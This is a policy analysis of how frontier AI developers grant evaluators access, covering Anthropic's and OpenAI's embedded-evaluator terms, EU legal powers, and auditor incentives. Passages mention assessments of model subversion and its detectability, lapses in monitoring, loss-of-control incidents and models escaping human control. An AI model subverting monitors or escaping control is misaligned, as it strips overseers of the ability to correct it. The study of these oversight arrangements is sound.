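Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, writes that the Commission and national regulators spent a year searching the risk assessments and audits for the most common dangers. But the Commission's investigations seem to have depended more on direct questions. According to KPMG's second benchmark, 58 formal requests for information led to 15 investigations, three of which had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine. This record rebuts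 the charge that the Commission is passive, but it doesn't show how much the audits contribute, which was Albert's question.

### Why coverage was so much better in Europe

Of the five measures of participation, Europe does better on coverage and range of risks, and New York probably does better on the number of specialist auditors. The table gives published minimums where the full number is uncertain.

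| Measure | New York, July 2023 to November 2024 | EU, first two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 11 audit firms | At least four firms; mostly the Big Four |
| Companies and systems | 31 organisations posted audits; number covered unknown | 19 of 19 services published, then 21 of 23 |
| Risks | Bias by sex and ethnicity | Compliance with many duties, including those on systemic risks |
| Access | Auditors often had to persuade tool sellers to share data | The law requires platforms to give auditors relevant data and access to premises |
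| Publication | Employer posts a summary, with no central collection | Platform must publish the report, but can remove confidential material |

The most important difference is probably the public list of companies that owe reports. The list doesn't improve the audits, but it lets anyone see that Temu and XNXX owed reports in 2025 and did not publish them on time. In New York, which has no such list, 155 students searched for weeks without identifying a single employer that had clearly broken the audit rule.

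A list works only if companies can't easily dispute that they belong on it. User numbers leave some room for dispute, but much less than an employer's own judgment of how heavily it weighs a score. Illinois's AI law also sets numerical thresholds, for computing power and revenue, which is a good start, but outsiders can't always see how much computing a private developer used or what it earned. Unless officials publicly name the developers that meet the thresholds, a missing Illinois audit could be nearly as hard to interpret as a missing one in New York.

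The penalties also differ greatly. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a platform with €10 billion in revenue could face a fine of €600 million. But heavy fines can't be the whole explanation, because New York had hardly used its lighter ones. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025. An employer with a damaging report therefore had to weigh the risk of a discrimination lawsuit if it posted the report against a fine that the city had apparently never imposed.

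The Commission had the information and staff to pursue a small group of companies it had named. New York's department had to watch a large and unknown number of employers, and it relied on complaints from rejected applicants to find possible violations. Part of the gap in participation would probably remain even if the two laws were identical, because global platforms have lawyers who track new rules, while some New York employers may never have heard of Local Law 144. Frontier developers are much more like the platforms in this respect.

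## What access do evaluators get by agreement, and what can the law compel?

Evaluators of frontier AI can see and publish only what their contracts with developers allow. The European Commission can demand access to a model without the developer's agreement, but it has had that power only since August 2026.

The most detailed public examples of these contracts date from autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic gave one evaluator broad access, while OpenAI gave four evaluators narrower access on terms that vary by evaluator.

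### Anthropic's three tiers

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said embedded evaluators should be able to watch models develop in training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

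Four weeks later it published rules of its own. Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic was developing three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
- In the third, they also have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second.

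METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's six staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models act as their developers intend. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share those details when they matter enough, after internal approval.

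METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Readers may still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they did with METR's heavily redacted October assessment.

METR accepted restrictions in return. The six staff work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the team to ask colleagues to check a puzzling result.

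SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review. Faculty also has limited access for now, although Anthropic announced it in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic wants to see whether newer partners can keep secrets and have the necessary skills before it gives them more freedom. The precaution is sensible, but Anthropic can currently block SecureBio's findings on biological weapons, though not METR's findings on loss of control.

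### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI based its agreements on particular questions. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with researchers and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

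The public knows most about the terms for Apollo Research's work on subversion at OpenAI. Apollo can query checkpoints and see relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning runs, including the model's reasoning where it is available. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says this access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

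Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. According to Apollo's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

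Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or gets a formal attestation from OpenAI. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might confirm this by finding a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the assessment.

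The rule protects OpenAI against an employee's honest mistake, and the company has some reason to cooperate because a refusal could be published. But some important facts may never be written down, such as a manager telling a safety team to drop an objection, and OpenAI effectively decides whether the public hears about those.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. METR will set its own priorities within that run, and its access includes checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and evaluation, and OpenAI's monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, but it has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).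 Goodfire is to have "deep access", which neither Goodfire nor OpenAI has defined.

### What evaluators had asked for

The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed terms for developers in general. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In a separate proposal for assessing alignment, METR said evaluators running their own experiments would ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools.

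AEF-1, an older standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's staff contributed to it, so it partly reflects what evaluators want from developers. The table compares METR's proposals on two of these subjects, access and transparency, with the fullest known terms at each company.

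| AEF-1 subject | Term | METR's October proposals | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems and data | Ideally what an employee studying similar questions would have | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for selected models and periods |
| Access | Staff | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
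| Transparency | Publication | Timely publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transparency | Limits | Openness about redactions and restricted access | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |

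The two companies differ more on access than on publication. Both allow an evaluator to reach an embarrassing conclusion and to say when missing evidence weakens it. But METR can investigate a suspicion at Anthropic even in areas that neither side expected to examine, while Apollo must negotiate again to look beyond four claims.

AEF-1's remaining subject is independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Complete operational independence looks impossible for an embedded evaluator such as METR's team, which uses Anthropic's hardware, offices and internal tools.

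### The fight over publication

Anthropic's terms were looser than those it had sought ten days earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as recently as 5 October. One evaluator said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

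Both companies dispute part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

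The companies worried most that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having the developer's employees observe evaluators as they worked, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But employees might speak less freely with a colleague listening, and an exclusivity rule could have prevented METR's four-company report if METR had been embedded at one of the four.

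Disputes over redaction are hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run could help competitors copy the method and help the public judge how quickly a dangerous ability is developing. A contract can name the categories of information that a company may redact, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular sentence falls into one of them.

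### Altman's promise of employee-like access

OpenAI's November announcement disappointed people who had taken Altman's September pledge literally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her comments. It also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before they have a substantive conversation.

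That rule could prevent the most useful conversations. An evaluator can ask to interview the head of monitoring, but won't know to ask for the engineer who has noticed an odd pattern in the logs. Von Arx similarly said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee with doubts about a safety claim may not want to alert the company first.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessment teams and sets different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

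OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking the safety claims in question.

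Ahmad's defence has some merit, because Apollo can test a claim about training rewards without reading every message in the company. But it defends a well-chosen set of investigations, and Altman had promised the kind of access an employee has. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference between the two either, since Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, also without standards.

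### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

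Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

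In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company also alleges a breach of trust beyond what the letter covered, and denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's earlier post on the thezvi blog, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged misconduct involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further than that.

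Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. The researchers have given specific accounts of what OpenAI told them, but they could have left out misconduct. OpenAI says it usually keeps employment matters private, so the public has no details with which to check its most serious allegation.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it did not pull back, at least not completely. Their concern about the effect on former colleagues is more credible. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, its remaining employees now know that it treats some communication with evaluators as a firing offence, and they can't tell from its public explanation which communication that is.

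### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough to show whether the provider is complying with the act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts.

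The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, including members of the panel, and they must be independent of AI providers. It can request access through an API, which lets software send queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the possible fines. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

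A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that fails to answer a formal request for documents or gives a misleading answer.

The Commission's power under Article 92 goes further than METR's agreement with Anthropic in one respect, because source code would normally reveal much of a model's architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR. The power may be narrower in other respects, since Article 92 doesn't mention a desk in the office, private interviews or internal messages. The AI Act also generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. It is therefore uncertain how far the Commission could examine unreleased models that a company uses only internally, which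 are the ones METR and Apollo most want to examine.

The public may also learn less from a compulsory evaluation. The act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code, and Article 92 does not itself require the Commission to publish what its experts find. An expert could have enough access to reach a damning conclusion but no right to publish it, whereas METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without Anthropic's permission.

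The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and no Article 92 evaluation appears to have become public in the four months since. The Commission would usually ask for documents before it asked for access to the model, and it could begin an evaluation without announcing it, so the lack of public evaluations doesn't prove that the power is unused. Developers that expect a formal request may also hand over more when the AI Office asks informally.

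Courts can also compel a company to hand over records. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal records through the court, including any that OpenAI has never offered to an assessor. But a lawsuit usually follows an alleged harm and can take years.

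### A right of access for researchers

The Digital Services Act goes further than the AI Act by giving outside researchers a way to get data. Article 40 applies to the very large platforms and search engines that must also undergo yearly audits, but not to AI developers as such. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work and can keep the data secure. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what platforms do about them.

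If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for a change, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. The detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025, so few studies can have gone through the whole process.

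Article 40 takes away the company's power to decide who gets access and whether a claim of secrecy justifies withholding data. OpenAI makes both decisions itself, limited only by its promise not to hide something merely because it is unfavourable. Article 40 also requires researchers to make their results freely available to the public, so a platform can't offer data in return for silence.

Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualified researchers use data that is already public. The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing this kind of access. Regulators can therefore penalize a company for violating a legal right of access, but a frontier AI developer that resisted for two years might have replaced the disputed model several times by then.

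Company promises such as safe harbours protect people who test a public AI product, but they don't give evaluators access to anything the company keeps private. An AI version of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could require developers to share records of incidents or samples of how people use a model. Applying it to the model's weights would be harder, because a university would have to protect a file that foreign intelligence services might want to steal.

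### Does compulsion remove the threat of exclusion?

Evaluators who work by invitation have to consider whether a harsh report will discourage future invitations. The best evidence that this matters comes from the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But Reuters reports that, by their own account, the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

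Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they must give something up for their privileged access, even if no one says so. This can affect a report even if the developer never threatens anyone.

A developer may still give access to an evaluator that has criticised it. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from models that automate research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of Anthropic's staff survey, and said the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is only one case, and other developers might react differently. Anthropic would also have found it hard to replace METR with an equally experienced evaluator.

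Whether a law removes the threat depends on who chooses the evaluator. If the law only requires a company to have an audit, the company can still drop a particular auditor, as X did when it replaced FTI Consulting with BDO after an unfavourable audit. Under Article 92, the Commission, not the developer, appoints the experts. Those experts might still worry about the Commission's opinion of them, but a developer couldn't end their access by declining to renew a contract.

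Developers' main objection to giving auditors access is the need for secrecy, and it applies to mandates as much as to contracts. But secrecy is a better reason to restrict what auditors publish than what they see. For its yearly audits, the DSA requires auditors to keep confidential material secret, but doesn't allow confidentiality requirements to undermine the audit. A frontier AI law could use the same rule. A regulator could then settle disputes over redactions, which now end with the evaluator objecting in public without being able to describe what was redacted.

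Security is a more serious worry, because thieves can target anyone with access to a powerful model. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes strong precautions for a small nonprofit. Staff log in with phishing-resistant authentication, most services require a preapproved device, and researchers can open transcripts only from models they have permission to study. These are METR's own claims. A law would also have to cover evaluators with weaker defences. One solution is for evaluators to work on the developer's equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The data then stays on the developer's systems, but the company may be able to see what the evaluators look at.

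Staff cooperation is the hardest thing to compel. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A legal right to complete records would have strengthened their position, but they would still have had to notice the gaps, which a helpful employee could have pointed out on the first day.

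The three researchers also had more material than they could read, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. A right to more records wouldn't have solved that problem without more time or people.

Compulsion might make employees more guarded. If an audit can lead to a fine, company lawyers will want to prepare staff for interviews and perhaps sit in on them. Anthropic's own analogy is a reason to think the arrangement could still work. It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Those examiners work alongside bank staff for long periods, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

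A law could also protect employees by giving them the right to speak to an evaluator in private and barring their employer from punishing them for it. They then wouldn't have to guess which conversations were safe. The law would still need to specify which secrets they may share, since that is the central issue in the dispute over the OpenAI dismissals.

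## How do payment and selection affect what evaluators report?

An evaluator who finds something damaging still has to decide whether to report it. If the developer chose the evaluator and can choose another next year, an honest report may cost the evaluator future work. A simple model with four quantities shows when that cost is high enough to keep an evaluator quiet:

- p is the chance that somebody later exposes the evaluator's silence.
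- L is what the evaluator would then lose through fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.
- d is how much reporting the finding raises the chance of losing the client.
- V is the value of the future work that the client would bring.

An evaluator who cares only about money reports the finding if

p × L > d × V

Suppose an evaluator that hides a finding has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost it $3 million. Reporting the finding raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, and the client's future work is worth $2 million. The expected cost is $300,000 for silence and $1 million for reporting, so the evaluator keeps quiet. With the other figures unchanged, reporting would cost less than silence if the chance of exposure rose above a third or the loss from exposure rose above $10 million.

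Few evaluators would hide a major finding outright. It is easier to soften a sentence or leave an awkward test out of the summary, and evaluators are less likely to be caught doing this because the dishonesty is hard to prove.

Now suppose a regulator assigns the auditor and the company can't dismiss it. In theory d falls to zero, and even a small risk of exposure makes reporting worthwhile. The company might still complain to the regulator and get the auditor reassigned, but with these numbers reporting is still worthwhile as long as d stays below 0.15.

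If companies still choose their auditors, a mandate doesn't have this effect and can make the problem worse, because a company that must have an audit every year is a more valuable client. If V doubles to $4 million, reporting costs $2 million and the chance of exposure has to exceed two-thirds. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, so a developer can't pay extra for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

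A law can also raise L. If an auditor caught staying silent would lose its licence and $12 million of business across all its clients, silence would cost it $1.2 million on average. That is more than the $1 million cost of reporting in the first example, but less than the $2 million cost of reporting after the mandate.

The model leaves out conscience, which matters a lot at nonprofits whose staff joined to reduce risks from AI. It also leaves out unintentional bias. Some psychologists think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, which would be a particular worry for evaluators who spend months in a developer's offices.

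### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where in 1996 the High Court introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and send the results to the regulator.

The system already had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

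The audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

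- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

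Towards the end, the engineers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect a re-check. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

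The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more violations at the factories assigned to them under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Some auditors still reported falsely, since 39 per cent of the particle readings under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

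About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group. Part of this difference is due to a few extremely dirty comparison factories, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and most of it was in waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

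The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed the behaviour of factories that expected someone to act on the results. Audits in Illinois may therefore have less effect, because the state's law doesn't require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations.

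The new rules improved the quality of audits but did not lead more factories to submit them. About 70 per cent of factories under the new rules submitted an audit each year, compared with 74 per cent of the other factories in one year and 64 per cent in the next. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't separate their effects. They doubt that any would work well alone. If a central fund paid auditors but didn't assign them, factories could still choose lenient ones, and if nobody re-checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without doing better work. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began.

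Re-checking would be harder for an AI regulator, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control, whereas engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. But a second team could rerun an evaluator's tests on a stored copy of the model, or read a random sample of the same transcripts.

Assigning evaluators at random every year would also waste time at a frontier developer, where a new team may need weeks to understand the systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client is expensive.

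### Emissions tests in New York

A fixed price does not keep testers honest if customers can still choose between them. New York State fixes the fee for a vehicle emissions test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 licensed facilities between 2007 and 2010.

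Most of the facilities also repaired cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same place the following year, and those who left could take their repair business elsewhere. Servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, so V in the model is far larger than the $27 test fee.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so with each additional rival, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

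Facilities weren't placed at random, and those in busy areas might differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. These facilities did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch facilities, but it had a larger effect on new facilities that needed customers.

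In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Licensing and inspections evidently didn't remove the pressure to please customers.

An AI evaluator's other business could similarly affect what it reports. A consultancy that hopes to sell a developer a large software project has more to lose from a harsh audit than a firm that only does audits. Adding evaluators also has a drawback, because each new one makes it easier for a developer to replace a strict one.

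### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl writes in the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency wouldn't give a bundle the top AAA rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor, and that many ratings no longer matched the risks.

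Other research supports parts of this account. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond market. Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies from the same year:

- Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.
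- Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two disagreed more about a company when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The second result is close to a direct test of V, since both agencies were rating the same companies.

Scholl argues that the risk of exposure did not keep the agencies careful because the penalties were a decade or so away and too small to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost market share immediately. He adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, were fined $745,000. A threat to shut down one of the few qualified AI auditors might be just as hard to believe.

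Having few auditors can also help, because a firm with a large reputation has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without regulators. Reforms have mostly let firms keep choosing and paying their own evaluators. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to charge upfront, so a bank that disliked its rating still had to pay, but it could choose a different agency next time.

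### Evaluators who refuse payment

Some AI evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, in line with its usual policy. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth, roughly the estimated price of a whole basic audit. METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, but it would have struggled to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts without them.

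The larger dependence is on access. METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and acknowledged that this had influenced the drafting. For METR, V is the chance to study the next incident or model, and refusing a fee doesn't reduce it.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they get invited back, CalMatters reported. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators. She quotes them in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

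These statements are good evidence that evaluators feel the pressure, but they don't show how often it changes a conclusion. Nobody in AI has yet independently repeated a sample of evaluators' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. METR has published harsh criticism of Anthropic and kept its access, so evaluators don't always give in to the pressure. An evaluator that admits to the pressure in print is probably handling it better than one that never mentions it.

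In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use several evaluation groups and give all of them the same access as in-house safety staff. This would ease the problem without changing who pays. In the first example, a second team with the same material might raise the chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.4. Staying silent would then cost the first team $1.2 million on average, so it would do better to report. A second team helps less if both teams are worried about losing the same developer's goodwill.

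### Should verifiers compete for clients?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks a market of private verifiers can work. In Fathom's version, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses expert organisations, which compete to check whether AI systems meet those outcomes. Companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise.

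In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a related system called regulatory markets. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving those outcomes, which officials struggle to do when technology changes quickly.

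Scholl considers Fathom's version weaker than Hadfield and Clark's. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose real penalties on a company, while a verifier in Fathom's system can do little except refuse to certify a client and lose its fees. Scholl expects verifiers to offer the minimum the government allows and compete on speed and cost. Customers may not object, since some might see light checks as a sign that a company concentrates on useful features.

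Freedman has also argued that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe. That is a fair warning about how people will receive the reports, but it applies just as much to government testers.

His strongest argument is that having the government assign verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also end the competition for clients that was supposed to drive better methods.

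The Gujarat experiment suggests a way around this. Auditors there couldn't compete for factories, but they could earn more by being accurate. A government could similarly assign more work, or better-paid work, to verifiers whose findings held up when another team re-checked them. Verifiers would then compete for the regulator's approval on the quality of their evidence. But the regulator would need a good measure of accuracy, which it lacks for many AI risks.

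A reward for accuracy also needs careful design. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model of regulatory markets in which companies and private regulators gradually copy whatever strategies pay best. They warn against "bounty incentives", which pay a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies learn to behave well when regulators look hard, so careful regulators catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better methods. The companies can then become reckless again.

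Bova and his co-authors recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The Gujarat pay scale similarly paid everyone, but paid the least accurate less. Both schemes depend on someone finding the mistakes. A missed pollution reading can come to light within weeks, but a missed flaw in a model might stay hidden until it contributes to a disaster.

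### Other ways to pay

Someone other than the audited company can pay the evaluator. The main alternatives differ in who pays and, more importantly, in who chooses the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Several developers, perhaps with governments | Depends on the fund's rules | Large contributors may gain influence over the fund |
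| Levy | Developers, through a compulsory charge | Usually a public body | Politicians can divert the money |
| Insurer payment | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover |
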